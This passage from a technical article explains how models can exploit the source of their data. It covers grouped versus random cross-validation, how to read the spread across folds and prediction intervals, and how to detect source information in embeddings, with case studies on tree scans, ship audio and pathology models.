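For each tree, the model outputs 33 probabilities, one per species. Lee and Benes trained a logistic regression to predict which dataset the tree came from using these probabilities alone. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 19% for always guessing the largest dataset. Some of this accuracy is unavoidable, because a correct species label narrows down the dataset, and 18 species occur in only one. But accuracy was still 60% for species that occur in several datasets.

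They also tested a single species, Norway spruce. A classifier given 105 measurements of each scan, such as its shape and point density, identified which of 12 datasets the tree came from with 91% accuracy. Always guessing the most common dataset would have been right 26% of the time, so the scans clearly contain information that identifies their dataset.

### What happened when species came from new sources

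Lee and Benes could not run a plain leave-one-source-out test for the 18 species that came from a single source, so they held out combinations of source and species. They divided the 25 datasets into five groups. For each group, they removed the trees whose species also occurred in another group, retrained the model from scratch and tested it on the removed trees. The group's other trees stayed in training and did not count towards the score.

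The main result covers only cells with at least 20 held-out trees and at least 50 remaining training trees of the same species and scanner type. That left 5,566 trees of eight species. The table compares accuracy on these same trees under the two splits:

| Species | Trees | Random split | Cells held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore maple | 24 | 79% | 0% |
| Silver birch | 210 | 91% | 25% |
| European beech | 44 | 93% | 34% |
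| English oak | 182 | 92% | 36% |
| Norway spruce | 1,983 | 95% | 55% |
| Scots pine | 3,048 | 96% | 69% |
| Douglas fir | 43 | 93% | 70% |
| European ash | 32 | 12% | 0% |
| All trees, counted equally | 5,566 | 95% | 60% |
| All species, counted equally | 8 species | 82% | 36% |

The two averages differ because spruce and pine make up 90% of the trees. The 60% therefore mainly reflects those two species. The 36% represents the other species better, but it gives 24 sycamores as much weight as 3,048 pines. No single species explains the 46-point drop in that average. When Lee and Benes leave out any one species, the drop is still between 41 and 50 points.

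Comparing scores on the same trees mattered. Subtracting the 60% from the leaderboard's 85.0% would have given a drop of 25 points instead of 35. The leaderboard's hidden test has similar numbers of trees from each species, which gives rare and difficult species much more weight.

Many training examples can still come from one source. When the model failed on all 24 sycamores, its training data contained 506 other sycamores scanned from the ground. The counts for each fold imply that all 506 came from one dataset.

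### Testing other explanations for the drop

Lee and Benes ran a count-matched control on one of the five folds to find out whether the model had simply lost too much training data. For each species and scanner type, they randomly removed as many trees as the holdout had removed. Accuracy was 94%, compared with 45% when they removed whole source groups containing the same number of trees.

The ordinary random split scored 89% in this comparison, five points below a model trained on less data. That should not happen, so the figures may not be exactly comparable. But a five-point discrepancy could not explain the 49-point difference between the two ways of removing trees. The main weakness is that the control covers only one fold.

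The fold results also show that the number of remaining trees doesn't predict the drop well. Accuracy on one set of spruces scanned from the air fell from 97% to 25%, although 408 other spruces scanned that way remained in training. Accuracy on spruces from mobile scanners fell only from 93% to 78%, with 115 remaining.

Accuracy can collapse when no remaining examples come from the same type of scanner, but it doesn't always. On beeches scanned from the air, it fell from 90% to 7% when none of the 1,647 remaining beeches had been scanned that way. On beeches from mobile scanners, it fell only from 98% to 84%, although none of the remaining beeches came from mobile scanners. Lee and Benes rightly kept both cases out of the main result, since a new scanner type is a different problem from a new dataset.

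The side effect of holding out cells seems modest. When Lee and Benes retrained without any trees from the held-out dataset, the drop shrank from 42 to 37 points. Some of the original drop may therefore have come from the model identifying the dataset and predicting one of the species from that dataset in its training data.

The drop occurs with more than one network. DenseNet-201, an older image network, fell from 86% to 46% on the eligible trees, and DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, fell from 92% to 49%.

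Lee and Benes made two of the errors described earlier, and they disclose both. They computed the average and spread of the image values from all 17,707 trees, including the held-out ones. This probably mattered little, since it involved six numbers and no labels. More seriously, they chose checkpoints by their score on the held-out trees. They did the same under the random split, so both scores are somewhat too high. The held-out score was probably raised more, because the best checkpoint for familiar sources is often not the best for new ones. Choosing checkpoints without using the held-out trees would then give a held-out score below 60% and a larger gap.

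### Forests in a single survey

Lee and Benes repeated the comparison on PureForest, a collection of laser scans from a French national survey. Each example is a 50-metre square of forest with one species. They used 22,993 squares from 137 forests and eight species. A network scored 93.6% when they split the squares at random between training and test sets, and 81.5% when they held out whole forests for testing. The 95% interval for this 12-point drop is 7 to 18 points. They calculated it by resampling forests, because squares from the same forest are not independent.

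Part of the drop came from losing training data. Accuracy on silver fir fell from 69% to almost zero. One forest supplied 717 of the 811 silver fir squares, so holding it out left only 94 for training. Among species and folds that still had at least 800 training squares, the drop was 9 points.

Lee and Benes suggest that the drop is smaller than the 35 points in FOR-species20K because one programme collected all the PureForest data. That is plausible, but the two tests also differ in the network, the species and the kind of example. A better test would compare the drop on new forests with the drop on new survey programmes, using the same species and network.

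## Read the spread across folds

An average over held-out sources can hide a source on which the model does no better than chance. Cross-validation also gives a score for each fold, and the fold-wise spread is how much those scores vary, usually expressed as a standard deviation. Papers often report it after the average, as in 0.89 ± 0.05, and a small value makes the average look reliable. The meaning of the spread depends on how the developer formed the folds.

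### Why shuffled folds agree

Suppose the engineer has eight new recordings with 200 segments each and holds out one recording at a time. The program's accuracies are 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.52. Their mean is 0.82 and their standard deviation is 0.173.

Suppose also that training on part of a recording gives the program no advantage on the rest, so its accuracy on each recording is the same under any split. If the engineer shuffled all 1,600 segments into eight folds, each fold would contain about 25 segments from every recording. The expected score would be 0.82 in every fold, and the scores would differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.025. That is a seventh of the spread under the grouped split, although the program is equally accurate in both cases.

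A random split mixes the sources within each fold, so their differences average out, while a grouped split leaves those differences visible between folds. The wider spread under the grouped split therefore shows that the program does better on some recordings than on others. It is not evidence that the program recognises recordings. A source gap would be evidence of that, but the gap is zero in this example, where the program does not recognise them.

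If a program memorises its recordings, its accuracy on every familiar recording rises towards 100% under a random split, so the recordings look equally easy even when the engineer scores them separately. The engineer can check for this by grouping the saved predictions from both splits by recording and comparing each recording's two scores. A recording that scores 0.99 when familiar and 0.52 when held out contributes much more to the source gap than one that scores 0.99 and 0.98.

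Close agreement between folds is also normal for a model that works everywhere. For a model with accuracy p and n independent test examples, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 99% accuracy and 1,000 examples per fold, chance alone gives fold accuracy a standard deviation of 0.003. A result of 0.990 ± 0.003 is therefore not evidence of either good generalisation or memorisation. Chance can also produce wide scatter when folds are tiny. If a model is right 80% of the time on every source and each fold has three examples, the standard deviation is 0.23. The developer should work out how much scatter to expect by chance before interpreting the spread.

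### From eight scores to a ninth recording

The score on each of the eight recordings is the program's true accuracy on that recording plus sampling noise. By true accuracy we mean the accuracy over an unlimited supply of similar segments from the recording. If the noise is unrelated to the true accuracy, the variances add:

s² = τ² + v,

where s is the observed standard deviation, v is the average sampling variance and τ² is the between-source variance. The engineer can estimate v by averaging p(1 − p)/200 over the eight scores, then subtract it from s² to get τ².

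The mean of k scores has a variance of s²/k. A new recording's true accuracy differs from this mean because the recording has its own deviation, with variance τ², and because the mean is uncertain. The variance of the difference is therefore τ² + s²/k. For a 95% interval, the engineer multiplies the square root of the relevant variance by 2.36, the value from Student's t-distribution for eight scores.

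| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed variance, s² | 0.173² | 0.0300 |
| Sampling variance, v | 0.025² | 0.0006 |
| Between-source variance, τ² | 0.0300 − 0.0006 | 0.0294 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.173/√8 | 0.061 |
| 95% interval for the mean | 0.82 ± 2.36 × 0.061 | 0.675 to 0.965 |
| 95% prediction interval for a new recording | 0.82 ± 2.36 × √(0.0294 + 0.0038) | 0.39 to 1 |

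The last calculation gives an upper limit of 1.25, so the table caps it at 1, the highest possible accuracy. These formulas are standard in medicine for combining a model's results from several hospitals or studies. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* (Snell, Ensor and colleagues, 2017) gives versions that also handle sources of different sizes. Its prediction interval uses k − 2 degrees of freedom instead of k − 1, which makes the multiplier slightly larger and would reduce the lower limit here from 0.39 to 0.37.

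The prediction interval matters most to someone about to use the program on one new machine. The interval for the mean is useful for estimating, for example, the total number of errors a company should expect across hundreds of machines. With 800 recordings and the same spread, the interval for the mean would shrink to 0.82 ± 0.01, but the prediction interval would still start at about 0.48, because more recordings don't make the program more consistent.

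Both intervals assume that accuracy follows a normal distribution across recordings, which eight scores can't confirm. These scores look more like two groups, with five at 0.88 or above, three at 0.74 or below, and none close to the mean. A cruder estimate avoids the assumption. If the ninth recording comes from the same process as the other eight, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has about a one in nine chance of scoring below 0.52, the lowest of the eight scores.

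None of these calculations covers a new kind of recording. If all eight came from one workshop, the prediction interval applies to a ninth recording from that workshop. The engineer should also list the individual scores and look for something the three worst recordings share, such as a microphone.

Medical guidance already recommends this kind of analysis. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* advises holding out each hospital or region in turn rather than using a single split, because this shows how much performance varies. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* includes the example of a study of 13 UK regions that reported average performance with both a 95% confidence interval and a 95% prediction interval.

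### When to transform the scores

An upper limit of 1.25 is a sign that the normal distribution fits badly. Scores near 1 can fall much further than they can rise, so their distribution is skewed. A common remedy is to calculate the limits on the logit scale, where a score p becomes log(p/(1 − p)), and then convert them back. The logit scale is unbounded, and any value on it converts back to a score between 0 and 1.

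Snell and colleagues tested this for the C-statistic, which is the same as AUC for two classes. They simulated 1,000 studies of 500,000 patients each, which made sampling noise negligible. When the strength of the predictor varied between studies, the raw AUCs were often skewed, and taking the logit removed much of the skew. They then analysed QRISK2, a model that predicts cardiovascular disease, in 25 general practices. The average AUC was almost the same on both scales, but the prediction interval was 0.69–0.97 on the raw scale and 0.67–0.92 on the logit scale.

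The effect is larger in the engineer's example. The mean of the eight logits converts back to 0.88, which is closer to the accuracy on a typical recording than to the average accuracy. The prediction interval becomes 0.21 to 0.995, with a lower limit well below the 0.39 from the raw scores. Eight recordings are too few to show which limit is more accurate. On either scale, the interval includes accuracies no better than guessing.

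The logit is most useful when scores lie near 0 or 1, or when an interval extends below 0 or above 1. It makes little difference for scores between about 0.3 and 0.7. It is undefined for scores of exactly 0 or 1, which are common in very small folds.

### Why 1,600 segments are not 1,600 tests

Treating all 1,600 segments as independent gives a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18/1,600), or about 0.010, and a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.84. The standard error from the eight recording scores is six times as large, because segments from one recording tend to be right or wrong together. By Baygin and colleagues' formula, the 1,600 segments are equivalent to about 40 independent ones.

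*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) describes a general correction for a fixed model tested on separate data. For accuracy, it subtracts the number of correct answers expected at the overall accuracy from the actual number in each source. It then squares these differences, sums them, divides by the square of the total number of examples, and takes the square root. In the engineer's example this gives a standard error of 0.057, close to the 0.061 in the table. The method also covers measures such as F1 that depend on the counts of each kind of right and wrong answer.

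Hong and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data with 50 to 200 sources of 100 to 300 examples each. When every pair of examples from a source was strongly and equally correlated (roughly like the effect of a constant hum in a recording), 95% intervals that ignored the sources often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time, while the corrected intervals contained it 91% to 95% of the time. Ignoring the sources did less harm when the correlation faded with the distance between examples (more like the effect of a passing lorry). Those intervals contained the true value about 74% to 93% of the time.

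The correction can also reverse a conclusion. Hong and colleagues trained a small random forest on data from two people in the smartphone activity dataset that Saeb and colleagues had used, then tested it on 25 others. Macro-F1 was 0.774, and they tested whether this was significantly above a benchmark of 0.755. Treating every record as independent gave a standard error of 0.004 and a p-value below 0.001. Treating each person as the independent unit instead raised the standard error to 0.020 and the p-value to 0.18. They chose the benchmark for illustration and warn that the method may break down when there are few sources.

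Dependence between segments can also inflate the estimate of between-source variance, τ². The sampling noise of 0.025 assumes that segments within a recording are independent, given the recording's true accuracy. If a lorry spoils 20 segments in a row, the real noise is larger and τ² is smaller. But sampling noise alone could explain the observed spread of 0.173 only if each recording's 200 segments were equivalent to about four independent ones. Dependence barely changes the prediction interval if the new recording is about as long as the old ones, because the new recording's score will contain the same kind of noise.

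### More ships or more hours

In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) measured means and spreads under both kinds of split for the task of identifying a vessel's type, such as tug or tanker, from underwater recordings. They compared two existing datasets, VTUAD and DeepShip, with their own larger one. All three come from the same network of underwater microphones off western Canada.

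Their grouped split kept all recordings of a vessel on one side, and did the same for background recordings from the same day. The table gives accuracy for Swin, an image network they trained on Mel spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. The figures after ± are spreads over five splits.

| Dataset | Vessels | Random split | Vessels held out |
|---|---|---|---|
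| VTUAD | 93 | 0.888 ± 0.003 | 0.416 ± 0.069 |
| DeepShip | 265 | 0.710 ± 0.029 | 0.588 ± 0.077 |
| UniqueShip | 3,175 | 0.826 ± 0.004 | 0.665 ± 0.012 |

VTUAD has the largest gap, 47 percentage points. Its published split, which appears to be random, gave 0.893, so the source gap probably affects earlier results on this dataset too. Chance can explain the spread of 0.003 under the random split, because VTUAD has about 60,000 one-second segments and testing on a tenth of them gives a chance scatter of about 0.004.

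When Hashemi and colleagues held out whole vessels, the spread grew to 0.069. VTUAD has only five tankers and nine passenger ships, so a test set with a tenth of the vessels contains about one of each, and a single ship can determine the score for its whole class.

A random split does not always produce nearly identical scores across folds. DeepShip's spread was already 0.029 under the random split. For that dataset, Hashemi and colleagues shuffled whole audio files instead of short segments, which left fewer independent pieces to average over.

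The spread across folds can be small even when the source gap is large. With vessels held out, UniqueShip had a spread of only 0.012 but a gap of 16 points. Each test set contained roughly 300 vessels, so the differences between vessels largely averaged out. If a fold contains g similar-sized sources, the between-source part of its variance is only τ²/g. A small spread across such folds means that the average is stable, but performance can still differ from vessel to vessel.

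The ranking of the models also changed between the two splits. ViT, another image network, scored higher than Swin under the random split (0.837 to 0.826) but lower on new vessels (0.650 to 0.665). The difference on new vessels is smaller than ViT's spread of 0.027, so concluding that Swin is better would be risky, but the random split gave no reliable evidence for ViT either.

Hashemi and colleagues also found direct evidence that errors cluster by vessel. They took 122,878 clips from vessels absent from Swin's training data and trained a second program to predict whether Swin had labelled each clip correctly. Given the vessel's identity and its draught (how deep it sits in the water), but not the sound, this program was right 76.8% of the time when its training data included other clips from the same vessels. On new vessels it was right 61.7% of the time, the same accuracy as always answering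 "correct".

A fuller set of facts, such as length and speed, raised the figure to 76.6% without the vessel's identity, even on new vessels. Distance from the microphone alone did not help. The hard vessels therefore share recognisable properties, and knowing this is more useful to a developer than knowing the standard deviation.

Two further experiments compared adding vessels with adding audio. With five hours of audio per class, doubling the number of vessels raised accuracy by 2.4 to 2.6 points. With all 3,175 vessels included, doubling the hours raised it by only 0.8 to 1.3 points. These figures come from one network and one region, but they suggest that a model learns more from new sources than from more audio of the same ones.

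More sources also make the test more precise. In the engineer's example, doubling the number of recordings would reduce the standard error from 0.061 to 0.043, while doubling the segments in each recording would leave it unchanged.

### Folds of one to four images

In *Leakage-Safe Machine Learning for Hydrogen Embrittlement Detection in 316L Stainless Steel*, Awais, Yaseen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell microscope images of untreated steel from images of steel charged with hydrogen, which can make steel brittle. They had 31 images from 14 regions of steel and held out one region at a time, so each fold tested on only one to four images. The best classifier, which used a simple description of surface texture, had a balanced accuracy of 0.79 ± 0.36.

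Each region belongs to one class, so a fold's score is the fraction of its images that the classifier gets right. A fold with two images can only score 0, 0.5 or 1. Awais and colleagues attribute the spread to these small folds but also argue that it reflects the real difficulty of new regions.

The first explanation fits the results better. The classifier labelled 25 of the 31 images correctly, or 81%. If it had been 81% accurate in every region, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of 0.27 to 0.33, depending on how the images were divided among the regions. The observed 0.36 is only a little higher, so it is weak evidence that some regions were harder than others.

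The spread also can't show whether the classifier learned anything. To test this, Awais and colleagues shuffled the labels between whole regions and repeated the full procedure 500 times. Three shuffles reached the real score, which gives a p-value of 0.008. They ran this test on the best of six classifiers, and a simple correction for that choice raises the p-value to about 0.05. The test also can't rule out that the classifier learned some other difference between the treated and untreated steel, such as how it was prepared or photographed.

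### AUC within folds and across folds

Small grouped folds also cause a problem for AUC, which can be calculated only when a fold contains both classes. The voice data in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* come from 24 people with Parkinson's disease and eight without. With five folds, each contains only one or two healthy people, so one unusual voice can change a fold's AUC considerably. If each person were a fold, AUC would be undefined because each fold would contain only one diagnosis.

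In the study's main comparison, AUC was 0.892 ± 0.046 over 20 random splits and 0.780 ± 0.132 over five grouped folds. Other settings differed between these two tests, including how the model weighted the classes. A second comparison changed only the grouping:

| Method | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the folds' AUCs | 0.899 | 0.723 |
| One AUC from all predictions pooled | 0.892 | 0.693 |

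The pooled method calculates a single AUC from the predictions in all the test folds. This avoids calculating an AUC on each tiny fold, but it compares scores from different models, which may be on different scales. Suppose one fold's model gives an ill person 0.9 and a healthy person 0.6, while another's gives 0.5 and 0.2. Both models rank their own pair correctly, so the average AUC across folds is 1. The pooled AUC is only 0.75, because the healthy person in the first fold scores higher than the ill person in the second.

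Averaging within folds measures how well one model ranks people, as long as each fold has enough of both classes. Pooling also depends on whether scores from different models are comparable, and it can be too pessimistic when they are not. In the voice data, the two methods give gaps of 0.18 and 0.20, so the choice hardly affects the conclusion.

A third option compares every ill person with every healthy person while still using one model for each comparison. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) describes a version called paired K-fold, which divides each class into K folds separately. It holds out every combination of one fold from each class, so five folds per class require 25 training runs instead of five. The method suits data like these, in which every source has a single class.

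### What repeating the split can measure

Repeating the whole cross-validation with different folds does not produce independent scores, because the same people appear every time. Even within one run, the training sets overlap. When the engineer holds out each of eight recordings in turn, any two of the models share six of their seven training recordings.

O'Connell and Speiser divide the variance of a cross-validation score into two parts:

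variance = sampling variance + (split noise)/R,

where R is the number of repetitions. Split noise comes from the particular assignment of examples to folds. Sampling variance comes from having this dataset instead of another of the same size, and repetition cannot reduce it.

The Parkinson's study contains both kinds of uncertainty. Over ten groupings of the same 32 people, the pooled AUC had a standard deviation of 0.063. Dividing this by √10 gives 0.02, the standard error of the average over groupings of these people. It doesn't measure how much the result would vary with a different 32 people. The researchers estimated that uncertainty for the source gap by resampling people, keeping each person's data together.

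Even that estimate leaves something out, because they resampled saved predictions without retraining the models. In O'Connell and Speiser's analysis, each example affects the score in two ways: through its own test result and through the models it helps to train. For ordinary K-fold with n examples, the main part of the variance is

(σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ)/n,

where σ_V² is the variance of an example's effect as a test case, σ_T² is the variance of its effect as a training case, and γ is the covariance between the two effects. The usual standard error, calculated from the test results alone, estimates only σ_V²/n. The missing terms can make the true variance larger or smaller. In one of their simulations, which scored predicted probabilities by squared error, these terms made up 45% of the main part.

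Their theory assumes independent examples, and they leave dependent data to future work. A developer can still apply it to grouped data by treating each whole recording as one example, provided that the recordings are independent and weighted equally. But the engineer's interval of 0.675 to 0.965 is only a rough guide, because it ignores the training terms and uses a large-n approximation with only eight recordings.

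A common correction, due to Nadeau and Bengio, replaces the usual variance of the mean of J fold scores, σ²/J, with

σ²(1/J + n_test/n_train),

where σ² is the variance of the fold scores, and n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. Ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation give J = 50 and a size ratio of 1/4. The corrected standard error is then 3.7 times the usual one, and further repetition hardly reduces it. Applied to the average AUCs in the voice data, the correction gives a gap of 0.175 with an interval of −0.02 to 0.37. O'Connell and Speiser show that this correction is exact only in special cases and can err in either direction.

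Their analysis also shows that for scores that average over examples, such as accuracy, the main part of the variance usually does not depend on the number of folds. This challenges the belief that using many folds makes the average less reliable because the training sets overlap more. AUC is different because ordinary K-fold compares only people in the same fold, so more folds mean fewer comparisons.

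*Beyond the Fold* measured how much scores can change depending on which people are assigned to each fold. The researchers trained networks to detect 12 facial movements in the BP4D+ dataset, using four random groupings of the people into three folds. For each movement, they multiplied the standard deviation of the fold scores by 1.96 to get a 95% margin. The average margin, which they call the noise floor, was ±0.065 F1. Margins ranged from about ±0.02 for common movements to ±0.156 for pressing the lips together, which appeared in only 3% to 6% of the images in a fold. AUC varied less, with an average margin of ±0.034.

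With five folds, the F1 margin rose to ±0.099. Scores vary more on smaller test folds, but the final score averages over more of them, so the wider margin doesn't make five-fold cross-validation less reliable by the same amount.

The researchers compare the noise floor with the average F1 scores of 17 published methods on BP4D+, which range from 0.627 to 0.668, and conclude that the ranking of these methods is largely unreliable. The warning is reasonable, but ±0.065 is the wrong margin for this comparison. It describes one movement in one fold, whereas the published scores are averages over movements and usually over folds. If three folds were independent, averaging over them would reduce the margin to about ±0.038, and averaging over movements would reduce it further.

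Testing two methods on the same folds also removes some of the noise from their comparison, because both are scored on the same easy and difficult people. In Hong and colleagues' activity data, the standard error was 0.020 for one model's score but 0.013 for the difference between two models' scores.

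## Look for the source in the latent space

Scores on new sources measure how much accuracy a model loses. To find out what the model has learned about its sources, a developer can study its embeddings. If segments from one recording lie close together and far from segments of other recordings in the same class, the embeddings encode which recording a segment came from, though the classifier may not use that information.

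### Draw one map and colour it twice

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose data from sources that the model did not train on, with several sources for each class and, if possible, several classes in each source.
2. Run the model on these data and save the embeddings, usually from the layer just before the final classification.
3. Project the embeddings onto two dimensions and plot one dot per example.
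4. Colour the dots by class, then colour the same dots by source.
5. Measure any pattern in the original embeddings, not in the map.

Held-out data matter because a network groups its training examples more tightly than new ones. Eghbal-zadeh, Dorfer and Widmer (2017), in *Deep Within-Class Covariance Analysis for Robust Audio Representation Learning*, trained a network to recognise 15 kinds of place, such as a bus or a library, from their sound. In the direction of greatest spread, the variance within a class was about ten times as large for new recordings as for training recordings, which a map of the training data alone would not have shown.

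The second colouring can also correct the list of sources. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) mapped lymph-node images from five Dutch hospitals, using embeddings from Phikon-v2, a pathology foundation model (a large network pretrained on microscope images of tissue). The dots formed three clouds, which did not separate tissue with a tumour from tissue without one. Three hospitals that used the same type of scanner shared one cloud, and the other two, each with a different scanner, had a cloud each. The scanner therefore seems to explain the pattern better than the hospital does.

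### What the maps distort

That map used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. A PCA map doesn't show a class difference along a direction with little variance, even if a classifier could easily use it.

Two other common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep near neighbours together instead. For each pair of points, t-SNE computes a probability p_ij that they are neighbours in the original space and a probability q_ij that they are neighbours in the map. It then moves the dots to minimise

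Σ p_ij log(p_ij/q_ij).

t-SNE penalises a map heavily when near neighbours land far apart, but only lightly when distant points land close together. It adjusts its distance scale around each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity, so a tight cluster and a loose one can come out the same size. UMAP links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, then pulls linked dots together and pushes others apart. In both kinds of map, which dots are neighbours is usually more reliable than the size of a cluster or the gap between two clusters. Both depend on their settings and random starting positions, so the developer should draw several maps.

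A model can also misclassify a class that forms a compact cluster. In *SincDPNet*, Chowdhury, Samui and Saha (2026) trained small networks to recognise seven kinds of bathroom sound and tested them in a bathroom not used in training. Basin-tap clips formed a compact cluster in their t-SNE maps, but their smallest network recognised only 8.2% of these clips and labelled most of the rest as the bathroom tap or the shower. They conclude that a compact cluster in two dimensions does not imply reliable separation in the original space.

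Their main maps come from two other networks, which makes the comparison less direct but arguably more informative. One network recognised 85.2% of basin-tap clips and the other still did poorly on them, although the two maps looked much alike. A cluster can be compact and still lie entirely on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. The test clips also came from one bathroom, and successive clips overlapped by about two thirds, so some of the compactness may reflect shared audio.

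### Measure eight segments

A small example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose the engineer has four new recordings with two segments each, and the embedding consists of two numbers, one for ventilation noise and one for the rattle:

| Recording | First segment | Second segment |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, good bearing | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Monday, worn bearing | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Tuesday, good bearing | (10, 0) | (11, 0) |
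| Tuesday, worn bearing | (10, 2) | (11, 2) |

The engineer first runs k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters around their averages. With two clusters, it separates Monday from Tuesday. Normalised mutual information, or NMI, measures how well clusters C match labels Y:

NMI = 2·I(Y; C)/(H(Y) + H(C)).

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a label or cluster, and I is how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the label. Each cluster is half good and half worn, so knowing the cluster doesn't help predict the class, and the NMI with class is 0. Knowing the cluster removes the one bit of uncertainty about the day, so the NMI with day is 2 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.

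The NMI with class depends on the number of clusters. With four clusters, k-means finds the four recordings, and the NMI rises to 2 × 1/(1 + 2) = 0.67 only because each recording has one class.

Nearest-neighbour agreement is the fraction of examples whose nearest neighbour has the same label, and it doesn't require choosing a number of clusters. Each segment's nearest neighbour is the other half of its own recording, so agreement is perfect for both class and day. When the engineer excludes neighbours from the same recording, the nearest neighbour always comes from the same day and the other class.

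The silhouette score also works without clustering. For each point, it is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to other points with the same label and b is the average distance to the nearest group with a different label. The full results are:

| Measure | Class | Day |
|---|---|---|
| NMI with two clusters | 0 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour agreement | 1 | 1 |
| Same, outside the segment's own recording | 0 | 1 |
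| Average silhouette | −0.12 | 0.83 |
| Best linear classifier | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, which is the important one, the day dominates the distances, but a threshold of 1 on the second number separates the classes without error.

A silhouette score computed by source needs no class labels, so it can be used on unlabelled new data. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) used it to compare how strongly pathology models' embeddings separated medical centres. The scores ranged from 0.028 for KEEP to 0.686 for PLIP.

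Nearest-neighbour and clustering checks can give different results on real data too. *Evaluating CLAP and MERT for Fine-Grained Cymbal Classification* (Starakis, Kaliakatsos-Papakostas and Alexandraki, 2026) compared two audio models on 2,800 strikes of 101 cymbals, keeping all strikes of each cymbal on the same side of the split. Nearby embeddings often shared a label, but the labels did not form strong clusters across the whole space. A developer who ran only a clustering algorithm would have missed much of that structure.

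### Train a classifier to name the source

Training a classifier to predict the source from embeddings tests whether they contain source information that the classifier can use, even when that information does not dominate the distances between embeddings. The classifier needs training examples from every source, so the test set should hold out groups within each source, such as new slides from a familiar hospital or new recordings from a familiar machine.

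The score should be compared with chance. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) collected 2,000 small tissue images of five cancer types from five medical centres, with 100 images for each of 20 combinations of centre and cancer type. The two largest centres supplied 500 images each, so always guessing one of them would be right 25% of the time.

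Knowing the cancer type, which the embeddings also contain, would not help a classifier guess the centre in this dataset. Each type comes in equal numbers from the three to five centres that supplied it, so a rule based only on type could get one combination per type right, or five of the 20, which is again 25%. Logistic regression on Phikon-v2's embeddings predicted the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time.

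### An index for hospital signatures

de Jong and colleagues also wanted to know which kind of information dominated. For each image they found the k = 50 nearest neighbours and computed a robustness index:

R_k = (neighbours of the same cancer type)/(neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts summed over all images. If the embeddings had no structure, about 21% of neighbours would match on either label, so the index would be about 1. Of ten models, only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

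Neighbours that share both the cancer type and the centre count in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls this index towards 1. A later version drops them. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues use it in PathoROB, a benchmark published in June 2026 with images from 34 medical centres. It counts only two kinds of neighbour: SO, with the same biology and another centre, and OS, with other biology and the same centre. The index is

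RI = Σ SO/(Σ SO + Σ OS).

The index runs from 0, when the centre dominates, to 1, when biology dominates. In the engineer's example, where days take the place of centres, every segment's two nearest neighbours outside its own recording are OS, so the index is 0. Scores on the two versions are not comparable.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives the range for Kömen and colleagues' 20 models as 0.463 to 0.877. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the work, reports that the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy.

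Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found a weakness in the newer index. On Camelyon, a set of 20,400 lymph-node images, the standard procedure looks at only 11 neighbours per image. The first SO or OS neighbour typically appeared at about rank 149, so between 54% and 90% of the images, depending on the model, contributed nothing to the index. Their alternative searches outwards until it has found five neighbours of each kind, then compares the average distances:

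margin = (d_OS − d_SO)/(d_OS + d_SO).

A positive margin means that images with the same biology from other centres are closer. With two neighbours of each kind and ordinary distances, the median margin for the engineer's eight segments is −0.65. Grisi and colleagues used cosine distance, which depends on the angle between vectors. They also let each image's neighbours vote on its class and its centre, which gives the two balanced accuracies here:

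| Model | Tumour or normal | Centre | Index | Median margin | Images with margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.662 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |

CONCH and Hibou-L have equally good class scores for tumours here, but their margins are near opposite ends of the range. Even with Virchow2, the centre matters at least as much as the biology for thousands of images.

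Ranking the 20 models by the accuracy of the neighbour vote on centres gave almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by median margin. A simple neighbour vote may therefore be enough to rank models. Unlike a linear classifier, the vote succeeds only if the centre affects which images are close together, so it measures whether information about the centre is dominant as well as whether it is present.

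Fine-tuning can rearrange the embeddings without changing task scores much. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten pathology models to give similar embeddings across scanners and stains, and the average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. They also compared Phikon-v2's clusters with other groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which averages 0 for random groupings and is 1 for identical ones. It fell from 0.46 to 0.01 for hospitals and rose from 0.00 to 0.67 for tumour status. But the ten models' average score on a benchmark of 63 clinical tasks rose only from 54.9 to 56.6. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuned models converged on a robustness index of about 0.9, with small changes in how well neighbours predicted the class.

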